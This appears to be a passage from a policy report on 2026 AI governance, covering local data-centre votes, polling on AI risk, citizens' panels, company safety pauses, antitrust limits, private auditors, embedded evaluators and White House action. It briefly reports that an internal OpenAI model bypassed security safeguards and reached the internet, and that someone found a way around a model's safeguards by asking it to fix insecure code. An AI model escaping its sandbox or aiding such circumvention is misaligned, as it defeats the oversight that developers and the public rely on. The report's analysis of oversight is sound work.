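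It is also unclear how many votes the issue changed. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among those who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link held after controls for party, ideology and demographics, but some people may have picked up their view of data centres from a candidate they already liked. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, yet Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

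### Forty local votes out of 41

On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limiting development in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large industrial projects. Voters approved five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, bans passed with 76% and 77% of the vote (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*).

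Some reports exaggerated these results. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) claimed that everywhere except Harwood, voters had banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Many of the measures were narrower. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes limits that apply only to sites using more than 25 megawatts of power, or that last only 180 days, and adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval. Some measures merely advised officials. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) noted one of the strictest, a Kansas measure that bans the most water-intensive data centres for ten years and that only another public vote can reverse.

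Towns that vote on data centres are not a random sample, because a vote usually requires someone angry enough to start a petition. Citizens, rather than officials, initiated more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones. But opposition is about as common nationally. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The towns did well on speed and enforcement, since a binding construction ban is simple to write and easy to check. But a town controls only its own land. If Urbana refuses a data centre, the developer can build in another town or state, and Urbana has no say over which models run there or what tests they had to pass first.

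### Data centres and loss of control are different worries

A vote against a data centre is not necessarily a vote against AI, though politicians can easily treat it as one. In the August survey, 65% of respondents opposed data centres in their communities, and the researchers asked people to explain why in their own words. Of all respondents, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% noise and other effects on daily life, and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and the companies behind it.

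Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* nevertheless calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future, and some evidence supports this. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres nearby, while those who think it will help society are more open to them. Someone who already dislikes AI may be quicker to object to the water use, so the two explanations are compatible. But a member of Congress who wants a mandate for safety testing needs better evidence than the result in Urbana.

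Better evidence comes from polls that ask about AI itself. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in October 2026 asked about several dangers separately, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The results were:

| Danger | Share who called it a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
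| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Hacking ranked first in a poll taken three months after the Hugging Face attack, so recent news probably affected the answers. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, which is a large share but half the number who worry about jobs. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to call the risk of extinction high (40% to 24%).

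CBS and YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September (margin of error 2.5 points). Most feared AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more feared people would use AI to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it.

A week later, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports that 64% held that view, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is strong support for the goal, but the question didn't mention any tradeoffs. Someone who wants human control of AI may still oppose a licensing agency, or a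 delay to a model that could help doctors.

Answers also depend on how pollsters ask. In the CBS poll, most people agreed that the United States must develop AI faster than China. When AP-NORC asked people how important various goals were, slightly fewer than half rated competition with China highly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A company opposed to regulation and a campaigner for it could each accurately quote the result that supports their position.

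### People want regulation from institutions they distrust

Most people in the CBS poll doubted that AI companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. They thought companies and government should share the job, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

Americans do not have much faith in politicians to handle AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of how President Trump was handling AI and 67% disapproved. Asked which party would do better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said neither could do a good job. In an older Pew Research Center survey, from August 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

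Polling specifically on Congress is weaker. Bernie Sanders told the Senate on 2 December 2026 that 81% of Americans think Congress isn't doing enough to regulate AI, and the Hindustan Times repeated the figure without naming a pollster. In the same speech he said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit data centres. That number is accurate, but *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) makes clear that it covers the whole of 2026.

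British opinion about regulators' powers is similar. In a late-2024 survey of about 3,500 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to stop the use of frontier models.

People seem to accept that elected bodies should decide (what Fritz Scharpf calls input legitimacy) but doubt that they will decide well (output legitimacy). Dissatisfaction with Congress is therefore a poor argument for leaving AI to the companies, which people trust about as little.

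### What legislators and officials know

Members of national parliaments rarely answer surveys, so most studies cover American state and local politicians. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials across the United States in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. A majority supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported regulation more strongly, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

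To test what gets legislators' attention, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Some emails, chosen at random, told a story about a person affected by AI, while others offered expert information. The stories drew at least as much engagement as the expert information. This raises some concern about the knowledge test, though a legislator who clicks on a story can still read the evidence afterwards.

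The best evidence from Britain is a public statement, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, that calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had backed it. The signatories came from several parties, but they chose to sign, so we can infer little from them about the views of the other 1,200 or more members. Votes are more reliable evidence where they exist. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

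Interviews can help explain why officials who want rules end up with weak ones. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. They also analysed 49 documents on AI governance from 19 states. The title uses two Sanskrit words in the economist Amartya Sen's sense: *niti* means formal rules and institutions, and *nyaya* means the justice that actually reaches people.

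In North Carolina, state agencies have many duties that make the AI systems they run visible to the state, but the people those systems affect have little power to contest decisions. Agencies must notify people who may be affected, though the document that requires this says it creates no enforceable right. The provisions on challenging and correcting AI decisions are only advisory. If an algorithm wrongly accused someone of fraud, as Michigan's did, these rules would give that person no claim to bring in court.

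Gaikwad and colleagues attribute this partly to divided authority. The executive can instruct its own agencies quickly, but giving residents a right they can enforce usually requires a statute, and then an office with enough staff to handle complaints. Council members said they made decisions with the knowledge, time and capacity they had. Nobody had exceeded or neglected their powers, and the plan assigns each missing protection an owner and a date, so the gap may close. The danger is that publishing a list of AI systems will lead people to trust the process before they have any way to complain.

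The study covers one state's own use of AI, and nine interviews can't establish how officials elsewhere think. But laws on frontier AI have a similar gap, since California residents can't sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework.

### Why legislators cannot defer to the experts

A legislator who feels uninformed might reasonably ask when most experts expect powerful AI to arrive. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AI that could outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an unusually good record of prediction) expected it in 2047.

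Despite this apparent agreement, a median does not show the range of views on either side of it. Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo had warned senators of dangers within a few years. They meant different events from the one in the survey, but if they were right, a Congress that planned for 2050 would be too late. The institute has also warned that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

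Experts disagree even more about danger. In a 2022 tournament run by the same institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The participants debated for months, with prizes for good arguments, but their estimates hardly converged. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

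Legislators can still use estimates like these. Even 0.38% is about 1 in 260, which justifies cheap precautions such as incident reporting and outside testing. It might not justify halting a valuable industry, whereas 10% easily could. The choice of estimate therefore matters most for the most drastic measures. Experts have no special authority on how much risk is worth taking, because that is a question of values.

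### Citizens' panels and the power they had

Polls record opinions that people may have formed in seconds. A citizens' assembly or jury instead brings together a small group, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, gives them time and evidence, and asks for recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but surveys participants before and after the discussion to measure how their views change.

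*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for how much power such a process has. The scale starts from an authority that could otherwise decide alone, such as a ministry or a company's board.

- **L0:** the authority decides by itself.
- **L1:** the public process informs the authority, which may ignore it.
- **L2:** the process produces a finished decision that stands unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a set procedure.
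- **L3:** the decision is binding.
- **L4:** the authority also commits in advance to hold a binding process whenever a certain condition is met.
- **L5:** the public process also controls when and how such decisions happen.

The table applies the scale to five exercises on AI and to the data-centre votes.

| Process | Participants | What became of the result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| British juries on explaining AI decisions (2019) | 36 people in two groups | The data protection regulator drew on it for official guidance | L1 |
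| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Anthropic trained a research model on it and used one clause for a public model | L1 |
| Meta's forum on chatbots (2023) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Meta was free to use or ignore it | L1 |
| Taiwan's online assembly on fraudulent advertisements (2024) | About 450 people | The legislature passed a law within months | L1 |
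| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI (2024) | 60 people | Ministers received it after EU negotiators had settled the AI Act | L1 |
| Advisory votes on data centres (2026) | Local voters | Officials may ignore them | L1 |
| Binding votes on data centres forced by petition (2026) | Local voters | The result became local law | L4 |

The British juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each met for five days. Experts argued for and against accepting AI systems that make more accurate decisions but can't explain them. The jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, and explanations for recruitment and criminal justice. If pollsters had asked whether AI should explain its decisions, a large majority would probably have said yes, and the poll would have missed this distinction.

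Meta's forum was a deliberative poll designed with Stanford University. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups online and questioned experts before answering the survey again. Afterwards, majorities in all four countries were willing to let chatbots sound human and learn from past conversations, as long as users knew about it. These views are useful for product design, but Meta chose the questions.

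Anthropic's exercise involved less discussion. Participants proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting about 38,000 votes on some 1,100 statements. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Public input therefore changed the list of principles, but it had much less effect on the models people use.

Taiwan's case is the most encouraging. In early 2024 the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to ask for views on online scams, many of which used AI-generated images of famous people. It then selected about 450 people to deliberate online. They supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for losses, and a law with similar requirements passed that July. The government already wanted to act and few people defend fraud, so the assembly may have mattered less than the timing suggests. Even so,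 it helped produce a specific law faster than Europe or America produced any of their frontier AI laws.

None of these panels could decide how much risk a frontier developer may take. Five of the seven entries in the table describe careful discussion with no binding power, while the local ballots with the most power gave voters no common briefing. Ovadya and colleagues warn against increasing a process's power before its quality is good enough, since that could bind everyone to a poor decision. They therefore treat quality separately from power, asking whether participants are representative and informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. A panel advising Congress on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable could start at L1 and still be useful if Congress had to reply publicly.

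### From opinion to law

Experiments suggest that public opinion on AI policy does not shift easily. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 American adults and told randomly chosen respondents that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The forecasts made people slightly more worried about losing their jobs but hardly changed their support for policies such as retraining or a basic income. If that holds for safety rules too, warnings like Hinton's may alarm voters without changing what they want Congress to do.

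Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments, 10,800 people in Britain and the United States read randomly assigned headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people worry more about catastrophe but no less about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. Politicians who want to address both therefore probably don't have to choose. But such experiments measure answers minutes after someone reads a headline, so they may not show what voters will think at an election months later.

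Even stable majorities often fail to get what they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared opinion polls with federal policy on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. They concluded that ordinary citizens had almost no influence independent of the wealthy and organised interests. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich agree on about nine questions in ten, so most people get their way about as often as the rich do. Both sides accept the 43% figure, which fits George Tsebelis's account of how hard it is to change existing law.

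Congress only partly followed public opinion in the energy bill it passed on 1 December 2026, four weeks after the local votes. The rule on who pays for power infrastructure responded to the complaint about electricity bills, which only 10% of people in the August survey had raised. But members also voted to speed up approval of the buildings that 65% did not want near them.

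## How voluntary rules, private auditors and executive control compare

The record of the alternatives weakens the argument that public distrust of Congress justifies giving AI oversight to someone else. In 2026 two developers paused some of their own work, a nonprofit put staff inside Anthropic, and the White House forced two models offline without asking Congress. Much of the evidence on these alternatives comes from the companies' own statements, which show what they promised but not whether they kept their promises.

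### Pledges and pauses

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Under a revised policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic needed nobody's consent to make this change, which drops the promise in a close race, when companies have the most reason to neglect safety. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while an equally capable rival carries on, the rival will still produce the dangerous model.

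California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But the AI blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for the law and kept its own policy alongside it. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the company's most demanding promises.

Both leading developers later paused some work. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said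 no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, but smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

No legislature could have acted as quickly, but each company decided for itself what to stop and will decide when to start again. Calls for restraint also had little visible effect on products. The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown in September, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

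### What it costs to slow down alone

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every four months, a developer six weeks behind its rivals will have models that can handle tasks only about four-fifths as long. Many customers can quickly switch to a better model, and their money helps pay for the next one.

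OpenAI made a similar complaint in *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's announcement. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that their September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they were making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Reliable checks would solve that problem, but they would not stop a company or a rival country that was determined to race.

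The technology investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic needed the government's help to slow down. He dared them to do it on their own, and said that if they didn't, he would know their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge. The company also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. But Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long, which is a fair indication of how much less restraint a developer thinks it can exercise alone.

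### Why the companies can't simply agree

A joint slowdown would spread the cost among companies, but it could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to release no new model before June, their customers could argue that the companies had agreed to limit output. Customers who win can collect three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for the clearest violations.

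Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already chosen competition and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

Each developer can still decide on its own to slow down, and developers can lobby together for a law. They can also usually write common safety standards, because courts weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. An agreement that every model must pass a certain biological test is therefore much safer legally than an agreement on a release date. This helps explain why the two chief executives described the problem differently. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*,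 Amodei (2026) called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" without government support. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Both can be right, since Amodei was partly discussing limits on the pace of progress.

The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, but that wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could prevent those lawsuits by granting an antitrust exemption, as it has for some agreements on defence production. It would need to draft the exemption narrowly, because companies that can lawfully agree to delay dangerous models will be tempted to use those agreements to hold back competition.

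### What the chief executives asked for on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. Developers would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before release. The government could temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. He still opposed a complete pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

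In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei also wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Because he heads one of those companies, his statement is significant evidence against relying on pledges. He wanted federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed, which emphasizes state power more than Anthropic's draft bill did in October.

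Altman and Brockman were less specific about institutions. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and society could relax those limits as safety methods improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. But OpenAI named no body to set the thresholds, check the evidence or punish a developer that ignored the thresholds.

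The company suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to measure capability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. At 1 in 5, its perplexity is 5, so lower is better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure. It also changes smoothly from one model to the next, so it suits a threshold better than a test that models suddenly start to pass.

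However, companies could compare perplexity scores only if they used the same text, divided it into the same units, and kept it out of their training data. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how far AI has surpassed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predicted the next word better than people, though those models were far less capable than people at most other things.

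Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should have less power over AI, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. His objection to the companies' role is about legitimacy, so it would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere. It applies more strongly to the 14-day wait, which Anthropic set for itself, than to a proposal that Congress can amend or reject.

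### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to combine public authority with private expertise. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they describe a system that works roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to achieve it.
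3. Every developer must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators write detailed rules and monitor their clients, and they compete to do this well and cheaply.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of regulators that fail.

Developers would pay a private regulator for its services, so it could offer salaries that a government agency can't. It could also change its methods without a new statute. Elected politicians would still decide how much risk is acceptable. The licensed verification organisations in the House's FRONTIER Act are a version of this idea. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reported in June that Amodei wanted the state to approve and inspect private evaluators.

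The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by measuring outcomes. That might work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for a bad regulator to stand out, but it would work badly for catastrophes. Suppose a regulator is so lax that its clients together have a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. There would still be about a 90% chance of no disaster in ten years. The government would have to judge the regulator on smaller incidents, which developers may not notice or report.

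An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better safeguard. Esther Duflo and three co-authors (2013) studied factories that normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories polluted less.

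Developers could therefore pay for their audits as long as they didn't choose the auditor. But regulatory markets depend on letting developers choose their regulators. A legislature could compromise by letting each developer choose its main regulator while the government assigned a second one at random to repeat some of the tests. These tests would be harder to repeat than pollution readings, because they involve judging whether a model is safe.

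### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer, with nearly the same access as its staff. Amodei committed Anthropic to this arrangement in September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

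Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could say.

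Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)). It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is that a bank can't remove its examiners, whose powers come from statute and whose agencies can order it to change its practices. METR has no such powers, so if it finds something alarming it can only publish. That is still an advantage over bank examiners, who must usually keep their findings confidential.

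Oversight teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with documents. Larger teams can fail too. The New York Times reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase, where traders in London were running up losses that eventually exceeded $6 billion.

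Embedded evaluators can also become too close to the people they watch. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia, to review its supervision of banks, and he found that its examiners were often too deferential to them. METR takes no money from the major developers, which removes one source of pressure, but Anthropic decides whether it stays. No government body licenses METR or sets standards for its work. A law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators who are chosen by a public agency and rotated between companies before they get too close to the staff.

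### What the White House can do by itself

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page accord, the companies agree to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Microsoft's leaders and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

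The accord creates no common auditor chosen by the government and sets no standard testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Auditors are to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Weak controls could therefore pass if they work as designed, as they could in Illinois's audits. The accord may still have some indirect force, because the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim of compliance as deception.

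Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that ordered companies to report incidents in October. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Gizmodo. This gives the task force better information, since intelligence agencies may know about foreign attempts to steal models and can assess dangers too sensitive for a public hearing. But much of its work will be hard for the public to see. Congress did not create the task force or define its powers, and if courts treat it as only advising the president, the Freedom of Information Act won't apply to it.

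The White House had already shown how quickly it could act. At 5:23 p.m. on a Friday in June, it used export controls to force Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the officials thought Amodei did not take the problem seriously enough. If a model really were helping people attack hospitals that evening, the country would need this kind of response, which Congress couldn't provide.

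However, the supposed danger may have been slight. According to thezvi, the method was to ask Fable to fix insecure code, and older models that remained available could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and its customers had little chance to contest the decision beforehand, and they would have had trouble doing so afterwards because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 export control law from most of the usual court review of agencies. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would at least have time limits.

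Speed is also of little use if the president doesn't want to act. Trump rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). A president who did want lasting rules would still need Congress for many of them. In June Amodei said that Trump's executive order on voluntary model reviews should make testing mandatory (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). But an order can impose a duty on private companies only if existing law gives the president that power, and the next president can cancel it.

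### Why international bodies need national ones

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The company suggested that developers and then individual countries could start applying the authority's rules before it existed.

The atomic agency's inspectors can enter a country's nuclear sites because its government agreed to inspections. If they find a violation, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. An AI agency would have the same limits. The United States could join by treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approved, a higher bar than the filibuster. Congress would probably also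 have to pass a law giving inspectors access to private companies.

Amodei's September essay ranked possible agreements by feasibility. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, came first, followed by joint testing before release and then a speed limit on self-improving AI (ABC News). China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. The two governments later agreed on a hotline for reporting incidents, which needs much less trust than inspections.

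### The alternatives against the five tests

Each alternative does better than Congress on at least one test, usually knowledge or speed, but none could impose lasting duties on every American frontier developer without a statute. Private regulators need a statute most, because without one developers don't have to hire them or accept their decisions. The table assumes that embedded evaluators work by invitation, as they did at Anthropic in late 2026.

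| | Company pledges | Licensed private regulators | Embedded evaluators | Executive acting alone | International body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Weak: the public does not choose directors | Fairly strong: elected bodies set the outcome | Weak: the developer chooses who comes in | Mixed: voters elect the president, but Congress has not approved the rules | Indirect: authority comes from member governments |
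| Knowledge | Strong: developers see their own data first | Potentially strong: fees can pay for experts | Strong but narrow: wide access, only six people | Mixed: good intelligence, few technical staff | Weak until governments admit inspectors |
| Speed | Strong: a company can stop its own work at once | Medium: methods can change without a new law | Mixed: quick to see a problem, unable to stop it | Strong: officials shut down two models in June | Weak: states must negotiate and ratify |
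| Independence | None: the company judges itself | At risk: developers pay and choose | At risk: access depends on the developer's goodwill | Mixed: less tied to developers, but open to political favour | Mixed: powerful states can block action |
| Enforcement | Weak: a company can rewrite its promise | Strong if developers can't operate without approval | Weak: evaluators can only publish | Strong where an existing law applies, weak elsewhere | Weak: states must carry out its decisions |
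| Needs a statute? | Yes, to bind rivals or safely allow joint limits on output | Yes, to license regulators and make developers use them | Not to begin, but yes to guarantee access everywhere | Not for emergencies that existing law covers, but yes for most lasting duties | Yes, in the US, for inspections of private companies |
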